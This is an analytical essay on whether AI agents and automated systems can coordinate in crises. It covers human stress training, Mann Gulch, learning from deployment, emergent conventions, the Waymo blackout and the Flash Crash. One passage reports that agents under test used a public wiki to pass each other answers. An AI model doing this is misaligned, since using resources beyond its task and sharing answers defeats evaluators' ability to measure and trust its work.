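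Stress can also interfere with learning. *Crawl, walk, run*, a discussion of military training, warns that intense stress, or too many new sources of stress at once, can overwhelm trainees who lack the necessary skills. *Enhancing Performance Under Stress* (Robson and Manacapilli, 2014) recommends that US Air Force trainees master the relevant skills before facing stressful conditions. The order of training may matter for AI agents too, though for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues' agents coped with new partners in new kitchens after training in two stages, whereas Jha and colleagues' single-stage attempt did poorly.

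Most of this evidence concerns individuals. Johnston and Patton (2022), in *Toward Understanding Development of Team Resilience during Stress Exposure Training*, studied whole US Army squads on a three-day course, but they focused on the soldiers' reactions to stress and attitudes to their team. A squad could do well on both and still fail to coordinate in an emergency that the course didn't cover. There was also no reliable empirical evidence for or against the broader claim that adaptability itself can be trained, so the US Department of Defense asked IDA, a defence research institute, to help design an experiment on it.

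### Mann Gulch

Laboratory emergencies do little harm, so researchers also study real disasters. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) examines a fire in Mann Gulch, Montana, in August 1949. Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters trained to parachute in, expected to contain the fire by the next morning. They were relative strangers, but their roles let them work together. The foreman chose the route and gave the orders. His deputy walked at the back and made sure everyone had understood the orders, and the others worked to contain the fire.

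The foreman, Wagner Dodge, had scouted ahead with a forest ranger, then told his deputy to lead the crew towards the river. Soon after Dodge rejoined them, he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch about 200 yards ahead. He turned the crew uphill and told them to drop their tools. Then he lit a second fire in the grass in front of them and ordered them to lie down where it had burned, since the main fire would have little fuel there. Nobody obeyed. Dodge survived in the ashes and two men escaped over the ridge, but the other 13 died, including the ranger.

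Weick argues that the crew stopped being an organisation before the fire reached them, losing both their understanding of the situation and their means of working it out together. The deputy was at the front, so nobody at the back repeated the orders, and he was more used to carrying out plans than making them. When the men then dropped their tools, they lost the equipment that defined their job. Weick suggests that by the time Dodge lit his fire, they no longer saw him as a leader whose strange order they should follow.

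This is an interpretation of a single event, and Weick claims only that it "seems plausible". He relies on Norman Maclean's *Young Men and Fire*. Maclean revisited the gulch with the two surviving crew members 29 years after the fire. An investigator had persuaded both men to change their testimony about the timing of important events.

There are simpler explanations for why the crew didn't obey. The noise was deafening, and the flames were soon moving at 610 feet per minute. Weick lists escape fires among the tactics firefighters have gained since the disaster, so the crew may have ignored Dodge because they had never heard of one. The two men who escaped over the ridge had stayed together, which Weick thinks helped them control their fear, but they may just as well have been faster or luckier than the rest.

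Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020) studied the deaths of 19 firefighters at Yarnell Hill, Arizona, in 2013. In *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, they looked for the trouble at an earlier stage, in "enactment", the way people's own actions shape the situation they then have to understand.

Whatever the crew's reason for refusing, the burnt patch shows a limit of safe fallbacks. It could have protected anyone who lay down in it, regardless of what the others did, so Dodge could use it without their agreement. But he couldn't save the crew unless they recognised it as safe. An AI system that finds a safe way out of an emergency may have the same difficulty if the other systems have to follow it and have never seen a similar solution.

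### From human crews to AI agents

Varied practice is the easiest part of this research to apply to AI. A developer can cut the link between two agents mid-task, replace one of them, or give a vital piece of information to a different agent. *Perturbation training for human-robot teams* discusses what training people and robots together in this way would require. Researchers would have to define the method precisely enough for a robot to take part and make it suit teams whose members have different abilities. Kang and colleagues' state blocking already does something similar by forcing training partners to take detours, but it disrupts only their movements, not their communication.

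The concept of surprise can also apply to AI agents, if it means only that an agent's expectations are wrong. The pilots with varied practice knew that something would fail but had to find out what. Hayler and colleagues, by contrast, told their language models that they would play with independently made partners. An agent that copes after such a warning might still fail if it had to notice that a familiar partner had been replaced. Developers could check this by running the same test with and without the warning.

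Language models have no body, so the physical side of stress has no clear counterpart in them. Kinney describes startle as an automatic bodily response to something sudden, and stress training seems to help partly by calming such responses. In McClernon's experiment, for instance, the trained group showed fewer physical signs of stress during the final test. Alarming language in a model's instructions may change its choices, but experiments on people with their feet in cold water don't show how, or whether practice would help.

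Shared professional training is a more serious difference. Pilots and smokejumpers learn common procedures and know roughly what a colleague in each role should do, so they have much less to work out when a routine breaks down. AI systems from separate developers may lack this shared training. If two companies each train their agents by disrupting their routines, the two groups may learn different ways of recovering that conflict, as the rules for emergency vehicles did in Hammond and colleagues' experiment. Joint exercises with both companies' agents would more closely resemble a human crew's training.

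People can also repair a misunderstanding by talking. A pilot can announce a failed engine in a second or two, and a colleague with the same training will know what it implies. Language-model agents can talk too, but those in Yi and colleagues' Minecraft emergency replied too slowly to discuss much before the flood arrived. Developers could agree on a few short warnings that an agent can send without composing a message. These would speed up the exchange but cover only events that somebody had foreseen. Dodge's crew, for example, had no ready-made phrase for an escape fire.

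## What systems learn from everyday deployment

Joint exercises can only cover emergencies that somebody has thought of. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that wider deployment gives a model more to learn from, because real use brings situations that no controlled training could anticipate. But most real use is routine. How much it helps in a crisis depends on which interactions the developer uses to improve the system and on how much the crisis has in common with everyday use.

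### The deployment loop

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company improves its driverless cars.

1. The cars record their driving.
2. A program called the Critic searches the records for poor driving.
3. Waymo generates better ways of handling each flagged event and trains the driving system on them.
4. The new version drives in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone.
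5. Waymo puts the new version on the road once its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

A language-model agent can learn from use without retraining. In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), agents served simulated bank customers. After each conversation, the agent found out whether it had succeeded, then wrote a rule ("when this happens, do that") into a searchable memory.

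Deployment records contain little about crises because crises are rare. The records are also one-sided. If cars from two companies block each other, each company can see what its own car did but not why the other car waited.

Next, someone or something has to notice the failure. Users sometimes make it obvious, as in an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), where a user asks for a yes or no and then has to repeat the instruction. Other users leave without complaining. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small model served simulated shoppers, some of whom gave up politely, and learned from the attempts that seemed to have gone well. Three of five runs collapsed almost immediately, after the system mistook between one and three polite goodbyes for success. The other two scored 55 and 57, close to the 62 of a version that knew the true outcomes. Failures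 to coordinate can be just as hard to notice, since two agents that are each waiting for the other produce no error message.

Trying to teach a model from its failures can also backfire. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models became more likely to issue a failed command again after seeing the command and its error message. They repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, although none of them would have chosen it before the failure. Seeing the command had a much larger effect than reading that it had failed. Larger models may be less prone to this, but the finding is a reason to be careful about giving an agent raw records of past crises as examples.

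### How little a crisis weighs

The update itself usually aims to reduce the average loss. Suppose that a fraction *ε* of interactions are crises, and that a crisis costs *c* times as much as an ordinary interaction. The share of the total loss that comes from crises is

$$\frac{\varepsilon c}{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon c}.$$

If one interaction in 100,000 is a crisis and its loss is 100 times that of an ordinary interaction, the crisis accounts for about 0.1% of the total loss. The table shows how several updates would change the total loss from 100,000 interactions if each ordinary one adds one point on average.

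| Update | Routine loss | Crisis loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99,999 | 100 | 100,099 |
| Routine loss falls by 1% | 98,999 | 100 | 99,099 |
| Routine loss falls by 1%, but crises cost ten times as much | 98,999 | 1,000 | 99,999 |
| Crises cost nothing, but routine loss stays the same | 99,999 | 0 | 99,999 |

If updates are judged by total performance, one that improves routine performance by 1% but makes crises ten times worse rates as highly as one that solves crises completely. A separate test of crisis behaviour before release would reveal the difference, but only if it included the right kind of crisis.

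The developer can also give crises more weight in training. Counting each one 1,000 times would make them about half of the loss. But a million interactions would contain only about ten crises, and a system that handled all ten well could still have a true failure rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes the rarity of dangerous events as the root cause of the difficulty in making driverless cars safe.

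Simulation can expose a system to more rare events. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) states that finding every unusual case on the road is impossible, so the company also simulates rare events, with traffic that reacts to what the car does. Gizmodo reports that Waymo plans to use an AI model of the physical world to generate scenarios its cars would otherwise probably not meet until it was too late to prepare for them. However, the simulated traffic can only behave as Waymo's models predict, and Waymo may have little evidence of how another company's cars would behave in an emergency.

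Frequent updates on routine data could also wear away more general skills, as extra practice in one kitchen did to Jha and colleagues' agents.

### The argument from near-misses

The best argument that everyday deployment can prepare systems for crises relies on near-misses, which are much more common than crises, so the records don't have to include any crises. For example, two cars edge towards the same gap before one stops, or two agents start to overwrite each other's work and one asks what the other is doing. Getting out of these situations takes skills that are also needed in a crisis, such as noticing that two plans conflict, yielding, asking, and switching to a safe fallback.

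Suppose a system must handle all five parts of a crisis, and success at one part doesn't affect its chances at the others. If it handles each part correctly 90% of the time, it gets through the whole crisis 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If near-misses raise its success at each part to 99%, it gets through 95% of the time. The system could therefore become much better at handling crises without having encountered one.

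Driverless cars have more of this kind of experience than almost any other AI system. Waymo argues that driving without a human reveals new situations that people might handle without noticing or simulations might leave out. Waymo (2026) reports that, across 170 million miles, its cars were in 92% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same conditions, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. The result for serious crashes is encouraging because they are rare.

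But the figures come from Waymo and compare its cars with human drivers. To measure what the cars learned from deployment, Waymo would have to compare them with a version that had not learned from it. Crash rates also leave out failures in which nobody crashes, such as the stand-off between two Waymo cars that inspired the Narrow Tunnel game. Some of the cars' ability to handle strange events may not come from driving. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead but the lane is clear. A component built with Google's Gemini model can use Gemini's general knowledge to prompt the car to take another route.

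Language models provide a more direct test of whether practice carries over. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model by self-play in noughts and crosses, a tiny form of poker, and a reduced version of Hanabi. The model then improved by 28.7% in a more complex poker game and 22.9% in a harder version of Hanabi. Using it in existing multi-agent systems raised scores on mathematics and other questions by 3.5% on average. However, the model played Hanabi with copies of itself, so the result doesn't show that it would work better with a stranger. Training on noughts and crosses alone also improved its Hanabi play, which suggests that some of the gain came from planning skills that have little to do with partners.

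Deployment also exposes systems to varied partners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents trained with a varied mix of co-players learned to adapt to each one during a game. This made them vulnerable to extortion, but the pressure each agent could put on the other led them to cooperate. The ability to form conventions can carry over too. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) trained models on examples of people settling on shared terms, and the models improved in tasks unlike the training data. Both skills need several exchanges with the partner, and a deadline may not leave time for them.

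The bank experiment is closer to real deployment, but its results depend on repetition. An agent using the Mistral Large model succeeded 1.6 times as often as a version without memory when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when it saw the correct actions after each failure. But the agent attempted the same 97 tasks four times, and in the first round it did about as well as the version without memory. Its memory was presumably filling with lessons from other tasks during that round, so rules learned from one request apparently did little for a different one. Tablan and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the memory system, also found that each of two models improved when it read rules the other had written. One developer's experience could therefore help another's system, at least when the same problem comes up again.

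Systems can also learn the wrong lesson from near-misses, because near-misses end well. Suppose Alice uses the light with 100 strangers and removes the wall for another 100. About half of the strangers who see the light guess correctly, earning her 10 points each, while every stranger who sees the animal earns her 5. Removing the wall is clearly better on average over the 200 games. But if her developer keeps only the highest-scoring games as training examples, all of them will show Alice using the light. To prevent this, the developer has to record near-misses as failures.

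### Conventions that suit insiders

The main argument against relying on deployment is that repeated interaction rewards conventions, which may be useless or harmful when dealing with an outsider. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired language model agents at random from a group of 24 and had each choose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its last five games, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group.

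Groups running on three of the four models agreed on one letter by about the fifteenth round, and groups running on the fourth took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. When there were only two letters, agents with no initial preference still settled on one more often than the other, because small differences in how they responded to past games added up.

Once a group had agreed, it usually kept its letter indefinitely. The researchers then added a committed minority of agents that always chose the other letter. The share needed to convert the group depended on the model and on which letter the group was using. It ranged from 2%, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67%, a majority. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without outside pressure. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

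These results make it hard to predict whether a deployed population would adjust to newcomers. Some groups were so easy to convert that one inflexible or faulty agent could spread a bad convention, while others would have kept failing to coordinate with outsiders even when the outsiders were a sizeable minority. Each group also ran on a single model from 2024 or earlier, so the experiment didn't test what happens when products from different developers interact.

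A group can have a high success rate without sharing one convention. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) trained neural network agents to communicate about images. In one version, they succeeded in 88.5% of exchanges but scored only 13.8 out of 100 for sharing a code across the population. Agents can learn a different code for each partner, and a developer who looked only at the success rate wouldn't notice. When agents could both send and receive messages, and learned partly by imitation, they succeeded in 97.4% of exchanges and scored 82.7 for sharing a code.

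Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, found that the same amount of practice may work well with one partner but not with another. Partners took turns describing ambiguous shapes for 50 rounds. Two copies of GPT-5 improved from 56% accuracy to 99%, and two people from 81% to 93%. Mixed pairs of a person and GPT-5 started at 54% and reached only about 70%. People often proposed short names, such as "ice skater", that the model didn't adopt. Instructing the model to write more like a person helped a little, but mixed pairs still did worse than two people.

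### Newcomers in an emergency

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested newcomers in an invented emergency. One agent could see and treat a sick alien, while the other had the treatment instructions but couldn't see the patient. Every character they sent used up a second of the available time, and a new patient arrived each round.

With 2,000 seconds, agents built on leading models wrote ordinary English and saved the patient 92% of the time. At the tightest limit, 150 seconds, English took too long. Pairs that could review earlier rounds together invented codes, such as "@L12gA" for a gentle 12-second tone starting from the left. Even these pairs usually failed, but pairs that couldn't hold reviews did much worse. Success at this limit nearly required a private convention, so simply discouraging conventions would make such emergencies harder to handle.

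After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced the agent treating the patient. The newcomer could see up to ten earlier rounds of messages and actions, but not the reviews in which the original pair had defined their code. Newcomers generally did better the more rounds they had seen, but some codes were much easier to learn than others. The table shows examples that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues chose to illustrate this.

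| Model that developed the code | Original pair's success | Success with a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 84.8% | 97.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5% | 45.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 93.9% | 54.5% |
| Opus 4.7, another run | 72.7% | 48.5% |

The most successful of the four pairs lost the most when a newcomer joined, so good routine performance didn't guarantee that an outsider could take over. A code's resemblance to English didn't reliably help either. Newcomers asked about terms they didn't know, for example by writing "P7?", but asked less often about terms they could break into parts, such as "12s" for 12 seconds. Developers could encourage codes of this kind so that newcomers spend less time asking what messages mean.

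Newcomers can also pick up conventions from a written record alone. In June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a public wiki, and used it to pass one another answers. Each agent ran for only an hour or two and kept no memory afterwards. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) found that a new agent chose between competing terms roughly in proportion to how often each appeared on the page. When one term was more common on the page and another was more common in the wiki's recent edits, the agent chose the page's term 72% of the time.

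Through copying, agents that had never met acquired a common vocabulary almost immediately, which would be valuable in a crisis. But they copied whatever they saw, whether or not it worked well, so the first to write had the most influence. Agents also developed different habits on different pages, and those that had learned from different pages could still misunderstand each other. All the agents came from a single developer's tests.

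### Whether a crisis is made of familiar parts

The near-miss argument holds only if everyday use includes every part of the crisis. In the earlier calculation, practice raised success at each of five parts to 99%. If one of the five never comes up in everyday use and the system handles it correctly only half the time, the system's chance of getting through the crisis is 48%. Further practice on the other four could raise that to at most 50%.

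The available results fit this premise. Yuan and colleagues' model improved at larger versions of games it had already learned. The bank agent improved at requests it had already received, but not noticeably at new ones. The pilots with varied practice coped well with a new combination of familiar failures, but were not clearly better at spotting an unrelated fault. None of these experiments involved a crisis among separately developed systems, so they support the premise only by analogy.

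Familiar parts may also fail in combination, as when a blackout makes every car request help at once. The calculation assumed that success at one part doesn't affect success at the others, an assumption that is least likely to hold when many systems are under strain.

Systems from different developers may also learn incompatible ways of doing the same thing, because practising a skill usually means practising one particular way of doing it. Hammond and colleagues' two models, for example, had both learned to yield to emergency vehicles, but in conflicting ways. Everyday deployment should help in a crisis to the extent that the parts of the crisis are familiar to every system involved and the systems have learned compatible ways of handling them. A developer can look for evidence of familiarity in its own records, but to check compatibility it also needs records or tests from the other developers.

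## Driverless cars in a blackout and trading programs in a crash

Two emergencies tested automated systems that had long operated in ordinary conditions. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road, although they could already cross junctions without working traffic lights. In May 2010, fast trading programs in US markets kept trading in their usual way while prices collapsed. The records of both events are detailed enough to show much of what carried over and what did not, although neither event was an experiment.

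### A blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the fire, explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where by convention all drivers halt and then take turns. By Waymo's count, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so this driving skill largely carried over to an unusually large outage.

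The failure came from a precaution that Waymo had introduced early on and that had worked in smaller outages. At a dark signal, a car with low confidence in its choice could request confirmation from a remote worker before moving. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

In March 2026, Waymo told a city hearing that about 70 remote workers were available at any given time for its whole fleet, as CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars around the time of the blackout, so there was roughly one worker for every 36 cars. A queue can grow long even if requests exceed capacity only slightly. If *r* requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer *a*, a car that asks after *t* minutes of overload waits about

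$$t\left(\frac{r}{a}-1\right)$$

minutes. With 11 requests arriving each minute and 10 answered, the wait reaches six minutes after an hour, with 60 cars in the queue. With nine requests a minute, the staff would keep up.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. CBS News gives 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. Dividing the 1,600 stoppages by the 7,000 signals doesn't give a failure rate, because the two figures count different things. One car could stall several times, and some stops may have had nothing to do with a signal. A car that waited ten minutes for confirmation and then crossed could appear in both totals. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports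 that Waymo's lawyer told state regulators in January that the number of cars stalled by delayed confirmations was a trade secret.

The cause is also uncertain. CBS News reports that the mobile network failed and cars lost contact with their base, while Waymo mentions only the backlog. The difference matters because extra staff would shorten the backlog but couldn't help a car with no connection. The two explanations may both be partly right, since a poor connection would also make each request take longer to answer.

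Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. This is consistent with the 7,000 crossings, but the two can't be fully separated, because the software determined when the cars would stop and request help.

Stopping to ask is a safe fallback for one car on a quiet street. In Cat and Dog, the burden on Alice of removing the wall is the same however many other people remove theirs, but the disruption a stopped car causes depends on how many others stop, and where. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing a jam could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult for remote staff if their system treats each car as independent.

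The stoppages also had the serious consequences of a crisis. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., but its chief executive didn't confirm this in the text exchange until after 8 p.m. The surge in requests had also slowed answers on the company's hotline for emergency crews, according to a summary of the March hearing by the city's transport authority, SFCTA. This made it harder for crews to get help moving a car.

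Of the five changes a crisis may bring, the clearest in the blackout was the number of parties needing the same thing at once. The payoffs changed too, because a stationary car could now delay a fire engine. Each junction was a fairly familiar problem, and most of the partners (Waymo's own cars and staff, and ordinary drivers) were familiar as well. We can therefore learn little from the blackout about how cars from rival companies would coordinate. It also doesn't show how much the cars' experience helped, because there is no comparison with less experienced cars on the same streets.

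### Fixing one cause at a time

After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts to help them cross dark junctions more decisively. It also began revising the confirmation checks to suit a larger fleet, and promised better emergency planning and updated training for emergency crews. Fewer confirmation requests should shorten the queue and make the cars less dependent on a connection, but they also mean that fewer uncertain decisions get checked. Information about a power cut also has to reach the cars, presumably over the same kind of network that failed in December.

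Later stoppages had different causes, so they don't show whether these changes worked. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how holiday traffic during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026 trapped Waymo's cars for so long that some ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours. In November, Waymo paused its service again after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

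The problem extends beyond one city. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by August, and its cars kept meeting situations they had no set response for. News reports are a poor guide to how often this happens, because they rarely cover cars that handle an unfamiliar junction well.

The three San Francisco stoppages began with a power cut, a traffic jam and a flood, but all ended with stopped cars blocking other people. A reliable way to clear stuck cars from the road would have helped in all three cases, whereas better handling of dark signals would not have helped a car with a flat battery. SFCTA reports that Waymo and city officials agree the company relies too heavily on emergency crews to remove disabled cars.

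On 23 November Waymo tried a simpler approach, pausing all service in San Francisco before the next storms arrived (Barmann 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). This fallback leaves no cars stranded, but it requires a forecast. An earthquake would strike while cars were carrying passengers, and might also damage the mobile network.

In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that, after the blackout, regulators should require some proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls in the same article for backup remote staff in case of a catastrophic failure. San Francisco's mayor has asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Pho's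 *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) describes a federal proposal to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

Common standards, unlike each company's own updates, could keep Waymo, Tesla and Zoox from teaching their cars conflicting ways to make room for a fire engine, like those Hammond and colleagues' two models learned.

### The Flash Crash

The second emergency involved many separate firms. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what is now called the Flash Crash. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints most of the report's summary.

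The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000. Many of the busiest participants were high-frequency traders, automated programs that buy and resell contracts very quickly. On an ordinary day they make trading easier for slower investors by buying from those who want to sell now and reselling a little later.

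Fears about European debt had already made traders nervous, and the value of unfilled offers to buy E-minis had dropped by 55% since the morning.

1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. Fast traders were among the first buyers. They built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually held.
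3. Between 2:41 and 2:44, they sold about 2,000 of these contracts, competing with the fund for the remaining buyers. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes.
4. All this trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
5. With too few outside buyers, the fast traders began passing contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holding by only about 200. The price fell by another 1.7%.
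6. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

The fund's program treated high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. That is often true in a calm market, but it fails when the same contracts keep changing hands. To see why, suppose that other investors trade *B* contracts a minute among themselves, and that fast traders resell each contract from the fund *k* times. If the fund sells *S* contracts in one minute, then in the next it sells

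$$0.09\,[B+(1+k)S].$$

Without any reselling, the fund's sales settle at about 10% of *B*. If each contract changes hands five more times, sales settle at about 20%. If each changes hands more than about ten more times, the fund's sales keep rising every minute. The fund had sold contracts on this scale before, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell on that occasion, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

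Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some in the industry doubted the regulators' explanation and suspected that the passing of contracts back and forth was a distraction from the real cause. The size of the sale can't be the whole explanation either. The fund's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the pause came, and it sold the other 40,000 over the next six minutes or so, while prices were rising. It was therefore selling more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall, but more people were willing to buy.

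### Old habits in a falling market

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every E-mini trade during the main trading hours of the day of the crash and the three days before it. It identifies two groups of traders that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. The 16 most active of these accounts were classed as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. The study assigned accounts to these groups using only the three earlier days, which makes its comparison of routine and crisis behaviour unusually direct.

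| | High-frequency traders | Market makers |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts active on an average earlier day | 15 | 189 |
| Share of trading, earlier days | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Share of trading, 6 May | 28.6% | 9.0% |
| Largest combined holding | About 4,000 contracts | About 1,500 contracts |
| Sold what they had bought before the pause? | About 2,000 contracts | No |
| Usual response to prices changed during the fall? | Not significantly | Yes |

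Kirilenko and colleagues compared each group's holdings with price movements second by second. Market makers tended to buy when the price fell, which cushions a fall. High-frequency traders tended to buy when the price rose and sell when it fell. The market makers' pattern changed during the crash, but the researchers found little evidence that the high-frequency traders' did.

The fast traders' routine behaviour therefore carried over almost perfectly, which was part of the problem. On the earlier days, about 99 contracts changed hands a second on average, so the 2,000 contracts that fast traders sold between 2:41 and 2:44 equalled about 20 seconds of normal trading. By the time of the pause, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts.

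The fast traders' experience helped their owners more than it helped the market as a whole. Keeping small holdings protected the owners from a falling price, as intended, but it gave the market little protection because the two groups together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund was selling. Regulators reached a similar conclusion about high-speed trading in general, the Los Angeles Times (2010) reports, finding that it helps others trade in good times but that prices can plunge when the fast traders leave in bad times.

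A trading agent that learns by trial and error could acquire the same habit. If it trained only on the three calm days, selling quickly would seem to cost almost nothing, because there were always buyers. Adding past crashes to its training would expose it to the danger of selling quickly, but it might learn the wrong response. Each firm's agent would profit by selling slightly before the others, so a market full of agents trained on the same crash could fall even sooner. To learn to keep a market stable, the agents would have to train together and be rewarded at least partly for the joint result.

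In the Flash Crash, market conditions changed more than the trading partners did. The same fast traders had been active all week, but the sale was unusually large and quick, holding contracts became riskier, and the worst of the fall took 15 seconds. Traders are also rivals, so a firm that stopped buying may have been acting sensibly for itself. Kirilenko and colleagues make no claim about what caused the crash, and a single event can't show whether prices would have held up if the fast traders had behaved differently. Their study also doesn't show how the firms had built or tuned their programs, so it can't show whether different training would have produced better behavior.

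### Stopping together and stopping alone

The pause worked by changing the rules for everyone at once. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange's safeguard triggers when waiting orders would push the price outside a set range. For five seconds, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but not trade. The exchange then held an auction to set a single price and returned to normal trading. The pause let buyers come forward without the price changing in the meantime, and nobody could gain by selling a fraction of a second before anyone else.

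It isn't certain that the pause ended the fall. The price had already dropped by more than 5% in under five minutes, and bargain hunters might have stepped in anyway. But the regulators found that buying interest increased and selling pressure eased during those five seconds.

Pauses had a different effect in the market for individual shares. Many firms had set their trading systems to stop after a sudden price move so that people could check the cause. At about 2:45 p.m. many of these systems stopped, but the market stayed open. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, and some feared a catastrophe that their strategies were not designed to handle. Some firms withdrew from the market altogether. Others switched to manual trading but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

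Sell orders kept arriving when few buyers remained. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from where they had started, some at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

Waymo's cars were more like these firms than like the exchange, because each car stopped by itself while traffic kept arriving around it. In both emergencies, automated systems detected unusual conditions and handed the decision to people, as designed, and too many did so at once. Recognising an unfamiliar situation is part of general coordination skill, but here it led to overload because the systems all had the same fallback.

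After the crash, the US securities regulator introduced automatic trading pauses for every share in the S&P 500. This gave firms a common rule, whereas before each had relied on its own. No authority can stop a whole city's traffic for five seconds, but a common rule could require driverless cars to clear the junction, if it is safe, before they wait for help.
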